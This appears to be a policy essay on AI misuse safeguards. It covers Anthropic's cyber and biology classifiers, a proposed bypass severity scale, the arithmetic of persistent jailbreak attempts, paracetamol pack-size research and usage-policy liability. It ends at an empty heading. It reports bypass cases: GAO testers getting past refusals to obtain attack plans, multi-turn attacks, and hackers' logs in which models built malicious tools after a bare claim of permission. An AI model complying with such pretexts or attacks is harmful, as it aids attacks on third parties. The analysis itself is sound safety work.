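Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model. If these results are right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new, and H for these requests was close to zero.

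Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the bypass, and it ran the tests itself. But it named rival products that anyone can try, so inventing this claim would be riskier than inventing a general assurance. To repeat the comparison exactly, though, outsiders would also need Amazon's report.

Anthropic also wrote that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. If Anthropic relayed CAISI's view accurately, the department's testers thought highly of safeguards the department had treated as a threat to national security. But Anthropic benefits from the statement and made it on the day the controls ended, and the praise includes no comparison of the two versions.

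#### Danger or pressure?

By Anthropic's own account, the June change blocked a behavior that added no danger and interrupted more programmers. A lab applying the threshold formula to those facts would have left the classifier alone, as Anthropic apparently did before the order.

By June 30, the government had shown that it could take Anthropic's best products off the market overnight over one embarrassing bypass. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and that the risk of another shutdown could have interfered with the listing. Bypasses had previously harmed nobody, or at most strangers, but now they harmed the company. Anthropic tightened the safeguard at exactly the point the government had complained about, and the government's pressure explains that change much better than the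 danger of the bypass does.

Building a special classifier for this bypass was a departure from Anthropic's stated approach. On June 12 it had argued that some narrow bypasses were to be expected and that its other layers of defense would deal with them. There may still have been a safety reason for the classifier. A safety margin is useful only if it keeps attackers out, and someone who bypasses a classifier to do harmless work may learn how to bypass it for something worse. Anthropic may also have taken the bypass more seriously in private than it admitted in public.

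Pressure explains the launch settings less well. Before any order existed, Anthropic had adopted the wide margin and doubled the staff working on cyber safeguards, knowing that the overblocking would frustrate users. It had also begun requiring business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study attacks, a change that it said had real downsides with customers. These decisions match what its tests found about the model's abilities. But Anthropic also made them knowing that government officials were watching. It had spent much of the spring working with them on an executive order about AI security, which the president signed a week before the launch.

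Government pressure can help by making a lab take account of harms that fall on other people, but only if the pressure is directed at the most dangerous problems. AISI had made progress toward a universal bypass using plainly malicious requests, and Anthropic treats universal bypasses as the most serious kind. But as far as the press reports show, the government acted on Amazon's narrower finding about work that defenders do every day.

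### A scale for bypasses, and whom it serves

The dispute over Amazon's report was fundamentally about severity, which nobody had an agreed way to measure. Anthropic therefore drafted a severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a bypass on four axes: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique, how easily the attacker can turn it into a working attack, capability gain (how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available), and breadth (how many different targets or types of attack it works for).

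The scores add up to one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. A bypass with no capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Otherwise, assessors can raise the calculated level, for instance if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it.

The scale would have helped Anthropic a great deal in June. Anthropic's evidence indicated that Amazon's bypass provided no capability gain, so the bypass would have been rated CJS-0 and the government would have needed another reason to act. A critic could fairly object that Anthropic designed the scale after losing an argument it thought it should have won.

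A common severity scale would also give officials some basis for telling a trivial bypass from a serious one. When researchers report a bypass, developers often dispute its severity, and the scale would at least narrow the dispute to particular scores. The rule against lowering a level works against developers, and Anthropic has committed to start deploying fixes immediately for the most severe class of bypass.

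Two features of Anthropic's draft need more scrutiny. It doesn't require an independent assessor, and the score that can end the whole assessment, capability gain, takes the most judgment. The Commerce Department and Anthropic could have filled in the same form in June and reached opposite results.

The second problem is that the scale measures capability gain against whatever is already available, including other AI models. This makes sense for a single bypass, since blocking one source of information achieves little when ten others remain. But if several labs release equally dangerous models with equally weak safeguards, bypassing any one of them adds little to what the others already offer, and each bypass can score close to zero. The scale would then show no serious problem at any lab, even though attackers could do far more than a year earlier. Judging safeguards by what peers do has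 the same weakness.

Besides offering the government a scale, Anthropic promised it earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. It also called for binding rules that would apply equally to all frontier developers. Such rules would give the public some protection from careless labs, and Anthropic some protection from sudden orders that applied only to it.

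### Loosening the biology filter

In biology, by contrast, Anthropic relaxed its blocking. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. On August 7 Anthropic announced a new classifier that diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model in its tests. People could now ask Fable 5 about their lab results or homework. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so professional biologists still couldn't use Fable 5 for research or drug development.

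The company still believed that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. It had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with advice from experts, specifying harmless uses in detail, and retraining the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. Loosening the threshold alone would have let through more of the dangerous requests as well as the homework questions. A better classifier can score an innocent question low enough to pass even a very strict threshold.

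Anthropic loosened the filter only as it got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which is what we would expect from a lab responding to danger. A lab trying to please annoyed customers would do the same, and Anthropic had promised from the start to reduce false positives. It has published how much diverted requests fell, but not how many harmful requests the new classifier misses, so outsiders have to take its word that the change didn't reduce safety.

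Professional biologists need a different remedy, because their legitimate questions look the same as dangerous ones, and a classifier that reads only the request can't separate them. Anthropic checks who is asking and removes some safeguards for people it has vetted. Among vetted researchers, the share of malicious requests should be far lower than one in 100,000, so the same formula lets many more requests through. The burden of wrongly blocked requests then shifts to people who can't easily get vetted, such as students or scientists at institutions that Anthropic doesn't know.

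### Removing the knowledge instead

Safety classifiers depend on the developer being able to inspect each request, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model. Moonshot faced this problem in October 2026 with its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, and removed cyberattack material from the training data. A model that has never learned a technique can't explain it, however the request is worded. This approach needs no blocking threshold, and the protection remains when people copy the weights.

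Fable 5's classifiers interrupt particular requests, and the user sees a notice each time. Moonshot's choice instead makes the model weaker for everyone who does security work with it, both attackers and defenders, and defenders get no notice when an answer is worse than it might have been. Anthropic's concealed safeguard also gave no notice, but Moonshot announced its restriction and applied it to every user.

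Removal is also less flexible than a classifier. Anthropic could block exploit development in Fable 5 and still offer it to vetted defenders in Mythos 5, because both use the same underlying model. It could also narrow its biology classifier after two months without changing the model. Moonshot would have to train its model again on the missing material to give defenders back what it removed. Anyone else with the weights, suitable data and enough computing power could do the same without Moonshot's permission.

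Removing knowledge from a model does not make it more likely to refuse, as FAR.AI's bypass of K3.1 Pro showed. Moonshot's protection depends on how much the removal reduces the model's usefulness to an attacker. Anthropic's capability axis has faults, but it is at least meant to measure this.

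## Raising the cost of casual misuse

A safeguard that experts can bypass may still be worth shipping if most misusers aren't experts. Even a weak filter might stop casual misusers, who give up after a little resistance. This is the most charitable explanation for why a lab ships a safeguard it knows is weak, because it doesn't require the lab to mislead anyone. The lab can even admit the weakness in public, since people who give up after one refusal are unlikely to read its technical documents.

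The explanation needs four premises:

1. Most people who would misuse a model have little skill or patience.
2. Small obstacles stop them.
3. People who give up on one model don't simply get the same help from another.
4. Casual misusers would do enough of the harm for stopping them to matter.

Even if each premise is mostly true, a filter can leave most of the harm in place. Suppose casual misusers would cause 60% of the harm, a filter stops 80% of them, and a quarter of those it stops find equally good help elsewhere. The filter then prevents 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 36%, of the harm, which could easily justify using it if it is cheap.

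### Unskilled, but not always impatient

Some of the best evidence about misusers comes from their own records. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex log the user's requests on the computer where they run. Some hackers exposed these logs online by mistake, and Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, collected them. *Keep going bro you've got this*, which Talos published in August 2026, reports no sophisticated attempts to trick the models. Most of the time the user simply claimed to have permission, and the model complied.

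The logs support the idea that many misusers have little skill. Novices could get a model to build malicious tools that technically worked, but they couldn't improve or repair them. One Portuguese-speaking operator repeatedly asked how to run code the model had written, and had it try about 1.9 million passwords without a successful login. Experienced attackers achieved far more with the same kind of help. In many of the novices' cases, their lack of skill seems to have protected their targets better than the safeguards did.

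The idea that misusers are impatient has less support. One person with little understanding of programming wanted a tool to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic, and seemed to already control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. The model objected repeatedly, but the user kept arguing, and by then the model had already supplied the basic tool.

But Talos could hardly have found the people who gave up, because someone who asks a chatbot for malware, gets a refusal and loses interest doesn't leave a server full of files. The sample also overrepresents careless criminals, since the careful ones kept their logs private. It therefore can't show what share of would-be misusers a refusal stops, though it does show that a flimsy excuse was often enough for those who carried on. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios, "I was hoping there would be a little bit more protection", but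 added that the models also have to serve people who look for software flaws for a living (Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026)).

Developers can more easily count the people who give up, because they can see every refused request and whether the user tried again. But their threat reports deal mostly with the accounts they caught. OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, stated that the company had found no evidence of its models giving attackers new offensive capabilities. That finding covers the people OpenAI had identified, so it doesn't show how many others gave up after a refusal.

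### The arithmetic of persistence

Suppose a filter stops 95% of single attempts. Someone who tries once has a 5% chance of getting through. If every attempt is independent of the others, the chance of getting through at least once in n attempts is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This reaches about 51% after 14 attempts and 92% after 50.

The same filter can therefore be very useful or nearly useless, depending on how persistent the attackers are. If 900 of 1,000 would-be misusers try once and the other 100 try 50 times each, about 45 of the casual group and 92 of the persistent group get through, so the filter stops 86% overall. If instead 100 try once and 900 try 50 times each, about 836 get through and the filter stops only 16%.

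Most people probably fall somewhere between one attempt and 50. If c is the chance that someone tries again after a refusal, the chance that they eventually succeed is

0.05 / (1 − 0.95c)

For a person who is as likely to quit as to continue (c = 0.5), this is about 10%. For one who continues 98% of the time, it is 72%. If the developer improves the filter so that only 2.5% of attempts get through, the first person's chance falls by about half, to 5%, but the second person's falls only to 56%. Improving a filter therefore causes the largest proportional drop among people who were already easy to discourage.

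#### Why attempts aren't independent

Real attempts affect one another, which can raise or lower the chance that repeated tries succeed. A filter usually gives the same request a similar score each time. If the 5% of requests that get through are all on subjects the filter has overlooked, someone asking about any other subject can try 50 times and fail every time. The chance of success then stays at 5% however many times people try.

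But attackers learn from refusals. Cisco tested open-weight models in November 2025 and found that attacks spread over several messages were two to ten times as successful as single messages (IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025)). An attacker who improves with practice can need far fewer attempts than the formula gives.

Attackers also share what they find. The security company Bitsight found bypass prompts from 2023 still circulating. If one of these still works, a casual misuser can copy it. A lab that ships a weak filter to deter casual misusers therefore has a strong reason to fix public bypasses first. DeepSeek released V4-Pro without fixing a public bypass, which is hard to reconcile with a serious effort to deter casual misuse.

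#### What a ban adds

Account bans can greatly reduce the advantage of persistence. If the developer closes an account after one in ten blocked attempts, chosen at random, someone willing to make 50 attempts gets through about 34% of the time instead of 92%, because the ban usually comes first.

The calculation assumes that the ban is final. A person who can open five accounts, one after another, gets through about 88% of the time. Axios reported that some of the hackers in the Talos logs appeared to be using stolen business accounts and access credentials. If the developer closes a stolen account, the legitimate customer loses access, but the hacker hasn't lost anything they paid for. Bans work best against people with a single account in their own name, which probably describes most casual misusers.

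### What a determined tester can do

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, four of the most widely used AI services. Its investigators asked two of them for help planning a bombing and the other two for help attacking the electrical grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that each service produced a feasible plan in less than 12 hours. The requests triggered safeguards on every service, such as refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got past these safeguards every time with common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

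Investigators tested each service only once and assigned the scenarios at random, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO didn't disclose which service had produced which plan, so the results can't be used to compare companies. All four tests succeeded, which is still fairly strong evidence that a determined tester could usually get through. If the chance of success had been one in two, four successes in a row would have happened about one time in 16. The companies told GAO they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests.

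The results are much weaker evidence about casual misusers, because the investigators' job was to keep going. Somebody who quit at the first refusal would probably have left without a complete plan. To measure casual deterrence, a tester would have to recruit ordinary people, give them a task that the model refuses, and record when they stop trying. The 12-hour limit also covers all the work of producing a plan, so bypassing the safeguards may have taken only a small part of that time. GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

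A more serious problem for the deterrence argument is that a small obstacle can deter many people only if it is a large part of the total effort. According to GAO, the models assembled existing information within hours, when the same work might otherwise have taken weeks or months. Anyone prepared to spend weeks on that research has good reason to spend an afternoon bypassing the safeguards instead. A bomber also has to do a lot of difficult and dangerous work after getting a plan, and casual people will drop out whether or not a chatbot refuses to help.

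### The case of smaller medicine packs

Public health researchers have studied small obstacles for much longer. In September 1998 the United Kingdom limited packs of the painkiller paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops. Overdoses can cause fatal liver damage. People could obviously get around the limit by buying more than one pack. The government adopted it partly because many patients who had overdosed told researchers that they had acted on impulse and taken tablets they already had at home.

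Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013), in *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths*, compared deaths in England and Wales after the pack-size law with a projection of the earlier trend. They estimated 17 fewer deaths per quarter by suicide or with undetermined intent, a fall of 43%, or 765 fewer deaths over 11¼ years. A more cautious calculation, which assumed that deaths would not have kept rising without the law, gave a fall of 35%.

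Hawton and colleagues note that the number of patients with non-fatal paracetamol overdoses in English hospitals did not fall, although the overdoses had become smaller. The limit therefore seems to have worked mainly by making each attempt less dangerous. Passing a suspicious request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, resembles that limit more closely than a flat refusal does.

#### The dispute over the cause

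Other researchers doubted that the law had caused the fall in deaths. In *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007) found that the death rate from paracetamol fell from 8.8 per million people in 1997 to 5.3 in 2004, but that deaths involving aspirin and antidepressants fell similarly. If fewer people were dying from drug overdoses in general, the new packs may have contributed little to the fall in paracetamol deaths.

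Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that aspirin is a poor comparison because the law limited its packs too. Antidepressants are a better one because patients get them only on prescription. A commentary published alongside the study, *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* (Buckley and Gunnell, 2007), pointed out that average paracetamol deaths had fallen from 212 to 154 a year, and said readers could be forgiven for finding the negative conclusion puzzling. Hawton and colleagues later adjusted for the decline in other drug poisonings and got almost the same result. Deaths from other drugs had fallen by 25%, but without the sudden drop that paracetamol deaths showed when the law took effect.

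The law probably saved lives, but nobody can be confident how many. The sudden drop disappeared when Hawton and colleagues measured from January 1998, when manufacturers began to change their packs, and studies in Scotland found no effect on deaths. *Pack size and paracetamol overdose* (2014), a commentary on later research, concluded that the effects were small. In *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 earlier reviews of attempts to make suicide harder. They found mixed evidence on deaths from paracetamol, but fewer hospital admissions in most of the early studies.

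#### Impulse and intent

The limit should work best against impulsive overdoses, and hospital interviews support this. *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* (Brand, Bale and colleagues, 2024) studied 127 patients at one hospital, 77% of whom had used tablets already in the home. The 17% who had bought tablets for the overdose scored higher on a scale of suicidal intent and had taken about twice as many tablets. The more determined patients had got round the limit, as a persistent attacker gets round an AI filter.

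*Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* describes how Ireland set lower pack limits than the UK, at 24 tablets in pharmacies and 12 elsewhere, and allowed only one pack per sale. Yet overdoses there were about as large as in England, because people used tablets from more packs. The researchers suggested that shops in the two countries may have enforced the sales rules differently. A stricter rule may have no additional effect if people can get around it just as easily.

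Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA, also reduced paracetamol pack sizes from February 2025 to limit harm from intentional overdoses. *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, a study of Australian patients, supports smaller packs as a way to limit impulsive overdoses, but describes them as unlikely to affect people who poison themselves repeatedly.

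The paracetamol studies show that a weak obstacle can reduce harm, but a chatbot's refusal is usually a smaller obstacle than a limit on pack size. Buying more tablets means another trip to a shop, during which the impulse may pass, whereas a person whom a chatbot refuses can try again in a few seconds. A published bypass also removes the obstacle for everybody at once, and there is no equivalent for pack limits.

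### Where the blocked users go

A filter achieves nothing if everyone it blocks gets the same help elsewhere. Suicide researchers have the same concern, because a person who can't use one method may use another. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a 2021 review, gives the paracetamol suicide rate after limits on pack size as 0.60 times the earlier rate, and the rate for other methods as 0.98 times (margin of error 0.94 to 1.02).

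These figures are consistent with little or no switching to other methods, but they can't rule out a lot of it. Paracetamol accounted for only 149 of the 4,830 suicides in 1997. If the law prevented 68 paracetamol deaths a year, as Hawton's estimate implies, and every one of those people had died by another method, suicides by other methods would have risen by only about 1.5%, which is within the margin of error. A general decline in suicide could also have hidden the increase.

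Whether people switch to another method evidently depends on the alternatives. After 13 countries made household gas less poisonous, suicides by other methods rose in eight, fell in two and stayed the same in three, according to a review that Steeg and colleagues cite. Switching can also reduce the harm. *UK legislation on analgesic packs*, an earlier study of the paracetamol law, found that ibuprofen overdoses increased afterward, but that the increase had little or no effect on deaths. A misuser who switches to a much weaker AI model may likewise do less damage.

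The Talos logs include a clear case of displacement. A Spanish-speaking operator spent a long time trying to persuade a model to look for weaknesses in small apps that run inside Telegram. The model refused, so the operator switched to an uncensored one, which did the work quickly. In at least one attack, the resulting AI agent copied a database of more than 1,300 users. The refusals delayed the operator but did not prevent the attack.

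More skilled groups may not think of this as switching. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reported in February 2026 that hostile users seldom keep to one platform and may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. A person who needs a closed model can also choose one that is much easier to bypass. According to Cisco Talos' *Spy vs. spy*, models are also shrinking and need less powerful hardware, so running one at home is getting easier.

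What the public gains from blocking someone depends on how likely they are to move and how useful the alternative is. If d is the share of blocked users who move and r is how much harm they can do with the new model compared with the old one, blocking prevents this share of the harm they would have done:

1 − dr

If 60% of the people a filter blocks move to a model that is half as useful for their purpose, the filter prevents 70% of the harm. If that alternative improves until it is 90% as useful, the filter prevents only 46%, even though it blocks as many people as before. A weak safeguard on a leading model can lose much of its value when another developer releases a better model.

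The lab that ships the filter benefits about as much when a blocked user goes to a rival as when the user gives up, because in both cases no embarrassing story links the lab's own product to the harm. The lab therefore has less reason than the public does to find out how many blocked users go to a rival.

### Many small harms or one enormous one

Some harms grow roughly in proportion to the number of people who cause them. Each fake intimate image of a real person is a separate injury, so if 10,000 people would each make one and a filter made 9,000 of them give up for good, there would be 9,000 fewer injuries. Making such an image with a capable tool takes only a photograph and a request, so getting around a refusal would be a large part of the total effort. Deterring casual misuse makes the most sense for harms of this kind, which Grok's image restrictions address.

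Unfortunately, people who want to cause these harms also have good alternatives. A fake image can humiliate someone even if it doesn't come from the best model, so a modified open-weight image generator with no working filter is enough. A filter on a popular app may still stop people who act on impulse and don't know about other tools, but it can't do much to stop someone who looks for them.

A biological attack is different because one capable person could cause most of the harm. Suppose 1,000 casual misusers each have a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out an attack, and five determined experts each have a one-in-1,000 chance. The casual group adds about 0.1 percentage points to the risk of an attack, and the experts add about 0.5. A filter that stopped 95% of the casual group and none of the experts would block nearly everyone who meant harm but reduce the total risk by only about 16%.

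Those chances could change as models improve. A model that guides a novice past each mistake makes casual misusers more dangerous and deterring them more valuable. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons after one model upgrade, and that biology experts judged some answers "dangerously accurate". Many of those users may have been curious or writing a thriller. An attacker also needs more than a dangerous answer. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model, ABC News reported.

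Cybercrime lies between these extremes, and AI is already helping people with modest skills do damage. Talos describes an operator, probably a novice or intermediate programmer, who used AI to turn public research on a software flaw into an automated system for stealing passwords and other credentials. The operator's target list had 9,180 internet hosts, and the files collected included information from 54 of them. One person of moderate ability could harm dozens of organizations, which strengthens the case for deterring such people. But this operator put a lot of work into the system and would hardly have given up after a single refusal.

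Deterring casual misuse is a plausible reason to ship a weak filter on an image generator, provided the developer keeps fixing the bypasses that anyone can copy, but it is a poor reason to ship a weak filter on answers that could help someone build biological weapons. The few people most able to use those answers are also the most likely to keep trying to get past the filter.

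## Usage policies and the shifting of blame

A usage policy doesn't block any request, while even a weak filter at least makes a misuser try again. Hardly anyone reads the policy, either. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, cite research on a large sample of internet users in which only 0.2% clicked through to the linked terms. Yet AI developers routinely publish such policies. A policy that did nothing to prevent an incident may still be useful to the company afterward.

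### What a policy covers and how a developer enforces it

Some rules in usage policies protect the public, for example by banning disinformation or harassment. Others protect the company, especially by banning customers from using a model's answers to train a competing one. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, examine both kinds and find that the rules prohibit more than the technical safeguards block. Some developers told customers not to use their models for professional advice, but the models did not refuse medical, financial or legal questions, so a customer could break the contract by asking a question the model would answer.

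When a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can learn of a breach from a classifier that flags a conversation, a staff review or an outsider's complaint. It can then warn the customer, suspend or close the account, or in principle sue for damages or an injunction (a court order to stop). Looking for breaches also affects innocent customers, because staff or software must examine conversations that those customers may consider confidential.

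A complaint doesn't always lead to action. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit by a woman identified as Doe, who had reported a ChatGPT user to OpenAI. She says the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict the user's account. Police eventually arrested the user, who faced felony charges of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

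The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor how people use it and has no user accounts to close. The license is nearly the only control left, and revoking it doesn't delete the copies people have downloaded. Licenses for open image generators such as Stable Diffusion almost always prohibit making fake intimate images of real people, but people have regularly modified these models to make such images.

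### Why the terms may not hold up in court

Henderson and Lemley start with how companies describe these terms to governments. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked for comments on the risks and benefits of openly released models. In response, Meta cited the usage policy for its Llama 2 model, which prohibits certain high-risk uses. The agency then treated contract terms as a possible safety measure in its report, which mentioned, as one option, having a government body review and approve model licenses before release.

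Henderson and Lemley found that model developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sought damages or an injunction to enforce its terms. They don't think cost is the main reason, since these are some of the largest companies in the world. Developers also had what they call perfect test cases, such as the people using Stable Diffusion to make fake intimate images. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that misused open models, but the developers of those models did not.

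Henderson and Lemley suspect that the developers hold back from suing because they might lose. A copyright license is permission to do something that would otherwise infringe a copyright, so the developer needs a copyright in whatever it licenses. It probably has none in a model's answers, and several developers disclaim ownership of the answers anyway or assign it to the user. Copyright may not protect the weights either, because a court could regard them as purely functional. In that case, the license for an open-weight model may not cover anything the developer has a copyright in.

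A developer could instead rely on contract law, because the user agreed to the terms. But federal copyright law can preempt, or override, state contract law, and courts in some parts of the United States won't enforce a contract that forbids copying that copyright law allows. A contract also binds only the parties to it, so if a customer posts a model's answers online, a stranger who never agreed to the terms can train a competing model on those answers. Henderson and Lemley expect federal laws against computer hacking and breaking digital locks to be of limited help too.

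The argument is strongest against bans on training competing models, which also raise antitrust problems. Rules against harmful use have a somewhat better chance of holding up in court. No court had tested either kind when the article appeared in 2025, so one victory for a developer could weaken the argument. A developer can also close an account without going to court.

The lack of lawsuits is only weak evidence that developers don't care about misuse. Suing an anonymous user with no money would achieve little. A developer that doubts its terms are enforceable also has a reason to avoid a trial, because untested terms can still deter people who believe they are binding, and a public defeat would end that deterrence.

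#### When it is good that nobody can enforce them

Henderson and Lemley are ambivalent about whether developers should be able to enforce these terms. They think courts have been much too willing to let internet companies create legal obligations by posting them on a web page. Enforceable terms could discourage honest research, limit competition and give companies something like a copyright where the law grants none. The effect on research matters most for weak safeguards, because outsiders may have to break the usage policy to test whether a model will help with a forbidden task. A company that could easily win damages for such a breach could threaten to sue the people who expose its weaknesses.

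If developers can't enforce their terms of use, they lose one of their few tools against misuse, particularly of open-weight models. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are harmful and ban them directly.

California's AI Transparency Act, which requires hidden disclosures in AI images, also sets terms for the contracts under which developers license their systems to other companies. The contract must require the licensee to keep the system able to add the disclosures. If the developer learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system.

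Unlike an ordinary usage policy, these terms have a statute behind them. But the 96 hours begin only when the developer discovers the change. The developer of an open-weight model may never find out, and the deadline gives it no reason to look for changes.

### How a rule that nobody enforces can protect the company

According to the liability explanation, a developer writes a usage policy mainly to influence who takes the blame afterward. Suppose a user causes $10 million of damage with a model's help, and a court would normally assign 60% of the fault to the developer. If the court reduces that share to 40% because the user broke a clear rule, the rule saves the developer $2 million, and it may have taken a lawyer only a few hours to write. A court might take the rule less seriously if the developer had never enforced it, but even a small chance of such a saving would justify writing it.

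Newman and Sawicki provide the best evidence on what the contracts contain. They collected the terms of 86 generative AI tools between January and May 2025, drawing on a list of the most visited web products and on a technology law firm's list of products its clients wanted to track. At least two research assistants read each set of terms. Most of the contracts limited what a customer could recover from the company:

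| What the terms do | Share of the 86 tools |
|---|---|
| Exclude or limit warranties | 97.7% |
| Rule out whole categories of damages | 96.5% |
| Make the user cover certain losses of the company | 87.2% |
| Waive claims for negligence | 84.9% |
| Fix or cap the amount of damages | 83.7% |
| Send disputes to arbitration | 54.7% |

Liability caps can be very low. Under Adobe Firefly's terms, a customer can recover no more than $100 or what they paid in the previous three months, whichever is greater. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $100, however large the loss.

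The clause most directly tied to usage policies is the indemnity, the user's promise to cover the company's losses. In 64 of the 75 tools with such a clause, it applied when the user broke the terms, and in 60 it applied to use of the service in general. On paper, a user who breaks a usage policy may have to pay the company's legal costs as well as lose the account. Newman and Sawicki describe users as "crumple zones" for copyright claims, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Only two of the 86 tools had terms promising to protect users against claims that the model's output infringed a copyright.

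About two-thirds of the contracts also canceled any earlier promises or statements by the company. US courts generally enforce such clauses, so a customer who relied on a company's public safety assurances may be unable to sue for breach of contract if those assurances were wrong.

These findings show that AI companies try to limit their liability, but companies in many other industries use the same kinds of clause. Arbitration clauses were less common in the AI companies' contracts than in an earlier study of online contracts across many sectors, where 66% had one. Newman and Sawicki studied what the contracts say, which may differ from how companies use them, and courts may refuse to enforce some of the clauses.

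The contracts also give the company the least protection where the harm could be greatest. The victims of an attack planned with a chatbot may never have agreed to its terms or waived any claims. The company could demand that the attacker reimburse it, but few attackers could pay. Shifting blame by contract works best against customers who complain about their own losses, and is a much less convincing reason for a lab to tolerate weak safeguards against biological weapons.

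### Raine v. OpenAI

OpenAI has used its terms as a defense in a lawsuit over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine. His family sued the company in San Francisco in 2025, claiming wrongful death, product liability and negligence (Carrier Management, 2025). The family relies partly on strict product liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, explains their argument that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

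OpenAI replied in a November 2025 court filing that Raine had broken its terms of use and intentionally worked around its safety filters by disguising what he meant, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes the filing's reference to the usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act."

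As the liability explanation predicts, OpenAI used a rule that had not protected a user to argue that the user was at fault. But the filing doesn't show why OpenAI wrote the rule, since a company's lawyers will normally raise any defense they have. A ban on using a chatbot for self-harm also has an obvious protective purpose.

The 100 referrals could help either side. OpenAI can present them as proof that its safeguards kept working. The family can reply that ChatGPT repeatedly detected signs of danger and still continued the conversation. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the family accuses OpenAI of failing to make ChatGPT disengage. OpenAI's claim that Raine got around the filters could also help either side. If a 16-year-old managed it repeatedly, a jury may conclude that he misused the product, or that the filters were too weak for a product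 that teenagers use.

The dispute is still unresolved. Mondaq's article, from early 2026, reported that the court had not decided whether OpenAI owed Raine a legal duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused his death. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California grouped the suit with 11 others against OpenAI (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI had supported the grouping and Raine's family had opposed it. The judge paused all 12 cases until a judge was appointed to manage them together. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in October the advocacy organization Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four more suits, which the organization expected to join the group.

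In an earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida allowed claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed in May 2025 but left open whether a chatbot counts as a product. The parties settled before the court reached the merits.

### How a known weakness can help or hurt in court

A developer accused of negligence has to show that it took reasonable care, and even an imperfect safeguard helps it do that. Test results and a published list of limitations can show that the developer took the danger seriously. But the same documents prove that it knew about the weakness, and the plaintiff will ask why it didn't fix it.

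American courts sometimes judge whether a company was careless by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a better filter would cost $1 million and reduce the chance of a $200 million accident from 2% to 1%. The expected saving is $2 million, so leaving out the filter looks careless. If the filter cost $3 million, leaving it out would look reasonable. A developer that knew about a weakness will find it harder to claim that it thought the chance of an accident was negligible. If a competitor already runs the better filter, the developer will also struggle to argue that the cost was prohibitive. An avoidable weakness therefore creates much more legal risk for a company than one the whole industry shares.

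Under strict liability, by contrast, how careful a company was is not the main issue. If the test is what an ordinary customer would expect, a warning in a long technical document may not help the company much, because ordinary customers don't read such documents.

#### Admitting the weakness

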